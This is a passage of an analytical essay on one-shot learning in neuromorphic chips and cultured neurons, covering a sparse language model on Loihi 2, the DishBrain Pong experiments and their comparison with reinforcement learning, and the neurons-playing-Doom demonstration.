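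The trigger is a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage in the neuron's branches. It normally follows input from a neighbouring region, but experimenters can also cause one by injecting current. *The calcitron*, a paper on a simple neuron model, describes an experiment that did this in a mouse running on a treadmill. After one plateau, the neuron responded to wherever the mouse had been within a few seconds of the plateau. A second plateau at a nearby location made the neuron respond there instead. This is strong evidence that plateaus cause the learning, because the experimenters chose which neuron would learn and when.

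Neuroscientists call the process behavioral time scale plasticity. It links events several seconds apart after one or a few trials, whereas spike-timing rules typically need dozens of pairings of spikes that occur a few milliseconds apart. New place fields are longer when the mouse runs faster, as expected if the neuron links everything within a fixed number of seconds. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) says the precise mechanisms are still unclear.

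Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, reduce the process to a rule for connections that are either on (1) or off (0). Plasticity is possible from 6 seconds before a plateau to 4 seconds after its start. In roughly the middle half of that window, weak connections grow stronger, and in the outer parts strong ones weaken. The model replaces this timing with chance. When an input arrives during the window, the following change happens with probability 0.5:

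active connection at 0 → 1

active connection at 1 → 0

Inactive connections do not change. A neuron has about 0.0005 plateaus a second, and each opens a window of 10 seconds, so the chance that a neuron is ready to learn at any given moment is

0.0005 × 10 = 0.005

The model has 25,000 input neurons and 39,000 memory neurons. An event activates 125 inputs, of which about 75 connect to any one memory neuron, and about 195 memory neurons are ready to learn it. Suppose the event switches on all 75 connections to one of these neurons, all of which were off before. If a later reminder leaves out a third of the event, the neuron still receives about 50 active inputs. Neurons that did not learn the event usually receive far fewer, so a firing threshold between the two levels reactivates the group that learned it.

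In simulations, the network recalled 30,000 events after one exposure to each, even when up to a third of the cue was missing. Random binary connections tolerated hardly any missing input. A Hopfield network, the classic model of such a memory, did about as well as the new rule, but its weights need many distinct values. Binary weights are easier to build because each memristor needs only two states. *Temporal credit assignment for one-shot learning utilizing a phase transition material* (2023) describes a memristor circuit that imitates the biological process.

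### Remembering an event and generalising from it

Recalling an event from part of it is different from knowing what the event implies about new cases. Suppose an object has 20 yes-or-no features, and some subset of them determines whether it belongs to a category. One example of the category is compatible with every possible subset, which makes

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

possible definitions. A perfect record of all 20 features does not favour any of them. The learner needs either more examples or a prior about which features tend to matter.

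Hajizada and colleagues' system had stored examples of every category after one clip of each, but it recognised only 55% of test images. Its accuracy rose to 90% after 24 more clips per category, which showed other objects and conditions.

Remembering separate events can conflict with generalising from them. Wu and Maass found that their rule makes the memories of similar events less alike, as human memory does. This helps someone distinguish where they parked today from where they parked yesterday, but to generalise, a learner has to treat similar events alike. Zador and colleagues describe a long-standing theory that the hippocampus quickly stores separate episodes, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many episodes have in common, partly from replays during sleep.

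Ordinary computers already have excellent one-shot memory, since a disk can store a training corpus exactly after one copy. Language models still need trillions of tokens because they lack a way to draw more general knowledge from each example, and the plasticity rule does not supply one. A hippocampus-like memory would be more useful to a robot that has to remember today's events tomorrow. The robot could also replay those events to a slower learner, so that it learns them without forgetting older ones.

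The mouse experiments also provide little evidence about learning from scratch. The neuron received signals from cells that already had place fields, so a single event could link it to a map the brain had already formed. Wu and Maass likewise assume that each event reaches the network as a neat, sparse pattern.

### A language model on 24 Loihi chips

Neuromorphic chips can now run small language models but cannot train them. Richter and colleagues start from measurements of a model with 370 million weights, spread over 24 Loihi 2 chips. Every weight is −1, 0 or +1, which turns multiplications into additions and subtractions, and a fixed-size memory replaces the transformer's attention.

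The researchers then made the model's activity sparser by setting every signal between −Δ and Δ to zero, with Δ learned separately for each part of the network. This removed about 80% of the arithmetic on the chips. They have not run the sparse version on Loihi 2. Instead, they estimate its speed from the share of arithmetic that remains, 0.20, and the share of signals between chips that are not zero, 0.67:

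speed-up = 1/0.20 × 1/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) ≈ 5.4

| System, at a length of 8,000 tokens | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, original model | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Loihi 2, sparse model (projected) | 224 | 75 | 23,200 | 1.1 |
| H100, original model | 13.2 | 9,900 | 51,600 | 1.4 |
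| Jetson, transformer with 500 million weights | 15.4 | 839 | 3,861 | 4.4 |

Loihi 2 does best at generating text. The H100 can process the tokens of a long prompt together, and it reads such prompts faster and with less energy than the original Loihi 2 version. The paper's headline figure, a 37-fold speed-up over a transformer on the Jetson, is a projection for reading 500-token prompts. At 8,000 tokens, the same comparison gives a sixfold speed-up.

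The H100 wrote only 13 tokens a second, which is suspiciously slow. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, and the chip could read that much from memory about 4,500 times a second. It therefore probably spent most of its time on software overhead, and better software could remove much of Loihi 2's advantage. Richter and colleagues call the Loihi 2 figures measured, but *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), which first reported them, describes them as estimates based on a preliminary implementation.

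None of this reduced the need for training data. Richter and colleagues trained the model on another 4 billion tokens to make it sparse, about 20 times as many as Patel estimates a person encounters by adulthood. The model's average score on reasoning questions still fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

### Why few people use these chips

*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) describes two practical obstacles, the small scale of many systems and their lack of support for training a whole network on the chip. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Overcomes Stumbling Block on Brain-Inspired Hardware*, which covers the BrainScaleS-2 experiments, the neuroscientist Thomas Nowotny doubts that in-the-loop training will scale to large tasks, because data has to travel back and forth between the chip and a computer. Nowotny also says that a chip that doesn't need the computer would take years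 to build.

The BrainScaleS-2 team claimed a thousandfold energy saving over a standard processor, but the engineer Charlotte Frenkel told the magazine that neuromorphic chips must also beat conventional hardware optimised for the same task. Comparing neuromorphic chips with one another is hard too. Hajizada and colleagues had no other neuromorphic system to test theirs against, because earlier ones ran only on the first Loihi.

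Their own design also scales poorly, because every prototype neuron has to be able to silence every other. 300 prototypes need about 90,000 connections, and 10,000 would need 100 million. They propose sending all the spikes through one central neuron, so that connections would grow in proportion to the number of prototypes.

Zador and colleagues think wider adoption depends on designing algorithms for events from the start, instead of pruning dense models as Richter and colleagues did. As an intermediate step, they suggest spikes that carry several bits, which Loihi 2 already supports. Johannes Schemmel, who leads the BrainScaleS-2 team, points out that digital computing has 60 or 70 years of software behind it, while analog researchers have to build everything themselves. That is a fair explanation of slow progress, but it doesn't show that analog chips would outperform digital ones with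 equal investment.

Intel may provide more of that investment. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new architecture modelled on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic one. Tan's benchmark is the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. AI racks draw thousands of times more.

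## Living neurons learning to play Pong

The Australian company Cortical Labs grows real neurons on a chip, whereas neuromorphic chips imitate a few features of neurons. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons learned a simple version of the video game Pong within minutes. Members of the same team later gave reinforcement learning programs the same number of rallies and found that the neurons improved more. This comparison bears directly on whether the substrate, the physical material that does the learning, affects sample efficiency.

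### How a culture plays

Kagan and colleagues took neurons from mouse embryos or grew them from human stem cells, and spread roughly a million cells in a single layer over a chip with 26,000 electrodes. Their system, DishBrain, connects this culture to a game with one paddle and no opponent:

1. Eight electrodes stimulate the culture to convey the ball's position. The choice of electrode gives the ball's height relative to the paddle. The pulse rate gives its distance, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.
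2. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer counts the spikes in two other parts of the culture. More activity in one moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
3. When the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second.
4. When it misses, the system stimulates random electrodes at random times for four seconds, at twice the usual voltage. After a four-second pause, a new ball starts in a random direction.

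The computer also scales the activity of the two motor areas, because otherwise a culture that was naturally more active on one side would push the paddle to the edge. Apart from this scaling, the rule for moving the paddle is fixed, so any learning has to happen in the cells.

A culture has no appetite or reward system, so the researchers based its feedback on Friston's free energy principle. If a culture acts to make its sensory input more predictable, it should come to favour activity that returns the ball, because missing brings random stimulation. Kagan and colleagues also suggest a more mechanical explanation, in which regular pulses stabilise existing connections and random ones disrupt them.

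### Improvement within twenty minutes

The main experiment included 101 sessions with 9 mouse cultures and 138 with 11 human cultures, each lasting 20 minutes. The three controls were chips without cells (80 sessions), live cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation (42), and a simulated paddle driven by random noise (38). Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the last 15. Average rally length rose only in the cultures that received the ball's position and feedback, and these cultures ended with longer rallies on average than all three controls.

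The paper's test statistics give a rough idea of the size of the improvement. If each session's later play was paired with its own earlier play, dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives the average improvement in standard deviations:

Mouse cultures: 6.15 ÷ √101 ≈ 0.6

Human cultures: 10.44 ÷ √138 ≈ 0.9

These are moderate to large effects, but sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 239 separate learners. The human cultures also started worse than the empty chips and the random noise, so part of their improvement was catching up. Other measures were less consistent. For example, the mouse cultures did not miss the first ball of a rally significantly less often than the empty chips.

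A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual feedback, while others received a period without stimulation before the ball restarted in a random direction. In a third condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time. Cultures in the third condition also received the ball's position throughout, so stimulation alone does not explain the improvement.

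Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. A trained culture is an extreme case of Hinton's mortal computation, since it may lose what it learned while it is still alive.

### Seventy rallies against three programs

In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues tested three standard algorithms against cultured neurons: DQN, which estimates the value of each possible action, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the probability of choosing each action. A culture played about 69 rallies in a session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70 rallies per training run. They trained each algorithm 150 times from different random starts and compared the results with 174 sessions using human neurons and 110 using mouse neurons.

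Each algorithm received the game in three formats. The first was a 40-by-40-pixel image of the difference between the last two frames. The second used four numbers for the positions of the ball and the paddle's two ends, again as differences between frames. The third gave only the ball's position, with its height recorded as one of eight segments to resemble the eight electrodes.

The table lists the significant differences between cultures and programs in the last 15 minutes, or the equivalent part of a program's training.

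| Format | Average rally length | Missing the first ball | Rallies of at least three hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Both kinds of culture beat all three programs | Human cultures beat PPO | Mouse cultures beat PPO |
| Ball and paddle | Both beat all three | Human cultures beat DQN and A2C, mouse cultures beat DQN | Mouse cultures beat PPO |
| Ball only | Both beat all three | Human cultures beat all three, mouse cultures beat DQN | Mouse cultures beat DQN, but A2C beat human cultures |

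The cultures were also the only players whose average rally length increased significantly. Human cultures had the largest percentage improvement, but a player who starts badly can get a higher percentage from the same final score. Going from 0.8 hits per rally to 1.2 is a 50% improvement, while going from 1.0 to 1.2 is only 20%. When given input in the ball and paddle format, A2C and PPO outplayed the human cultures in the first five minutes.

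Khajehnejad and colleagues trained the image versions of the programs for tens of thousands of rallies, and all three eventually passed the cultures' final level, so the cultures were ahead only at a low standard of play. The cultures could not have practised for as long in one stretch, since 10,000 rallies would take about 48 hours and the cells did not tolerate more than an hour and a half of testing.

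### Weaknesses in the comparison

The three algorithms are poor representatives of what software can learn from little data. All are model-free, and Khajehnejad and colleagues describe DQN as having low sample efficiency. *Biological Neurons vs Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop version of the study, used the same three. The 2025 paper leaves model-based methods for future work, although programs such as EfficientZero V2 were available by then. Tuning learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change the outcome, but such tuning does not give DQN the ability to plan.

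The inputs are a more serious problem. To play, a learner has to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. The cultures received this information, because the choice of electrode depended on the ball's height relative to the paddle. In the ball-only format, the program received the ball's height in the game as a whole but nothing about the paddle. When the ball was in the fifth segment, the right move might be up, down or staying still, and the program's input did not determine which.

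The ball and paddle format has a similar flaw if the researchers implemented it as they describe. The program receives only the changes in the ball's and paddle's positions. If the ball moves from (20, 10) to (19, 11) while the paddle stays still, the program receives (−1, +1, 0, 0) whether the paddle is directly in front of the ball or at the other end of the screen. The networks for both position formats also had no hidden layers. Adding two hidden layers to DQN brought no overall improvement, but extra layers cannot recover information missing from the input.

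The image format is therefore the best remaining test, although a stationary paddle disappears from an image that shows only differences between frames. The image programs also had to learn to find the ball among 1,600 pixels, while the cultures received its position directly. The small number of electrodes, which Khajehnejad and colleagues present as a handicap for the cultures, may have been an advantage in this game, because a short description of the ball's position, the one thing that matters, is easier to learn from than a picture.

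The researchers matched the number of rallies, which is only one way to count experience. A culture spent eight seconds on feedback and rest after each miss, which added up to about nine minutes of a session. The game updated about 65,000 times in the remaining 11 minutes. A player who returns the ball more often also gets more experience from each rally. A fairer comparison would give a program the same eight-electrode signal and count game updates as well as rallies.

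Neither study tested whether a culture could apply what it had learned to a changed game. Khajehnejad and colleagues list long-term learning and generalisation as open questions. Researchers could begin by swapping the two motor areas halfway through a session. A culture that was still learning from feedback should get worse and then recover.

### The argument over sentience

Kagan and colleagues called their cultures intelligent and sentient, which attracted more criticism than the learning result did. In the letter *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers discuss why scientists widely reacted negatively to the paper. Judging by the reply from Kagan and colleagues, these researchers accused them of overselling the work, using unsupported terms and leaving out earlier research.

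In that reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues said they had meant "sentience" in a modest technical sense. Their original paper defines it as "responsive to sensory impressions", which does not require feelings. They proposed that future papers include glossaries, and conceded that their introduction had not cited the earlier studies their critics named.

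Others questioned whether the cultures were playing Pong. The NESS (2022) called the game a metaphor, arguing that predictable stimulation simply reinforced random firing that happened to be in the right direction. An outside neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the results "super cool" but unsurprising, and described them as simple circuit responses. Both descriptions are compatible with fast learning. DQN also learns without any concept of Pong, by starting with random actions and reinforcing the successful ones.

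### Doom on the CL1

In 2025 Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a commercial machine that keeps neurons alive on a chip and lets customers program their stimulation. In February 2026 the company posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game in which the player explores a building full of enemies. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reports that Pong used about 800,000 cells. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the neurons played clumsily and their character died often. Cortical Labs says the demonstration could lead to low-power computing.

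Doom is much harder than Pong, but the software around the neurons also does much more. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) describes the code, which the independent researcher Sean Cole published. One neural network converts the screen and the distances to walls into stimulation. The neurons respond with spikes, and a second network, the decoder, converts the spike counts into actions. PPO, one of the algorithms the cultures beat at Pong, trains the software on an ordinary computer.

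This arrangement could learn Doom even if the neurons learned nothing. Suppose the first network learns to stimulate one spot whenever an enemy appears, and the cells there always respond with a burst of spikes. The decoder can then learn to shoot whenever it detects that burst, and the neurons only pass a noisy signal between two trained networks. Cole also warns that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it starts to choose the actions itself. DishBrain avoided this in Pong by using a fixed rule to move the paddle.

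Cole's code includes settings that replace the decoder's output with zeros or random values, so others can test how much the cells contribute. Buntz concludes that nobody has yet shown that the neurons can implement the policy. A stricter test would fix both networks after training and give the neurons a new task, so any further improvement would have to come from the cells. Until someone does this, a better Doom score is not evidence that living tissue learns from less data.

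### Separating the tissue from its algorithm

Even in Pong, where the cells do seem to learn, the cultures differ from the programs in many ways, any of which could explain why they improved faster. The cultures are made of living cells, are wired differently, change their connections by rules that researchers do not fully know, and receive different inputs and feedback.

The study itself contains evidence that the substrate may not be the reason. In an earlier version, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, also tested a program based on active inference, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action. The program keeps a table of how strongly it favours each of three actions in each of 37 × 8 × 8 = 2,368 situations, defined by the ball's distance, the ball's height and the paddle's height. It also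 keeps an estimate of risk, Γ, and adjusts its preference for recent choices in proportion to

1 − 2Γ

Γ starts at 0.55, which gives a factor of −0.1, so the program at first tends slightly to avoid its recent choices. Successful play lowers Γ. At 0.3 the factor is +0.4, and the program starts to repeat its recent choices. A version that stored its last seven situations and actions did as well as the human neuron cultures, and better on some measures, but a version that stored only the last three did not.

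An ordinary computer can therefore match the cultures at this game. Unlike DQN, A2C and PPO, the program was given the paddle's position and used a table small enough to fill in quickly. Its success could come from those advantages or from its learning rule.

Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that if such simple cultures can compete with deep reinforcement learning, making artificial networks larger may not be enough to match biology. But the cultures were probably the larger networks in this experiment, with around a million cells. The programs' last hidden layer had at most 512 units, and the position versions had no hidden layer.

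The 2025 paper also reports that connections between parts of the culture changed during play but not during rest. Learning would produce this pattern, but stimulation alone might too, because it can change how neurons respond and the cultures received it only during play. To separate the two effects, researchers could replay the stimulation from one culture's game to another culture that has no control over the paddle.

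Human cultures ended with slightly longer rallies than mouse cultures, which Kagan and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. However, the comparison is difficult because the cultures differed in more than species. The human cells came from stem cells and were ready for testing after about 80 days, while the mouse cells came directly from embryos and were ready after about 10. The cultures may also have differed in their mix of cell types.

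Drugs would allow a cleaner experiment, because they could block changes in the synapses while leaving the cells able to fire. If the improvement disappeared, that would show that the neurons were learning by changing their connections. To find out whether the tissue itself matters, researchers would then have to simulate those changes on a computer, with similar wiring and the same input. If the simulation learned in the same number of rallies as the culture, the advantage over DQN would come from the algorithm and the wiring, which software can copy.
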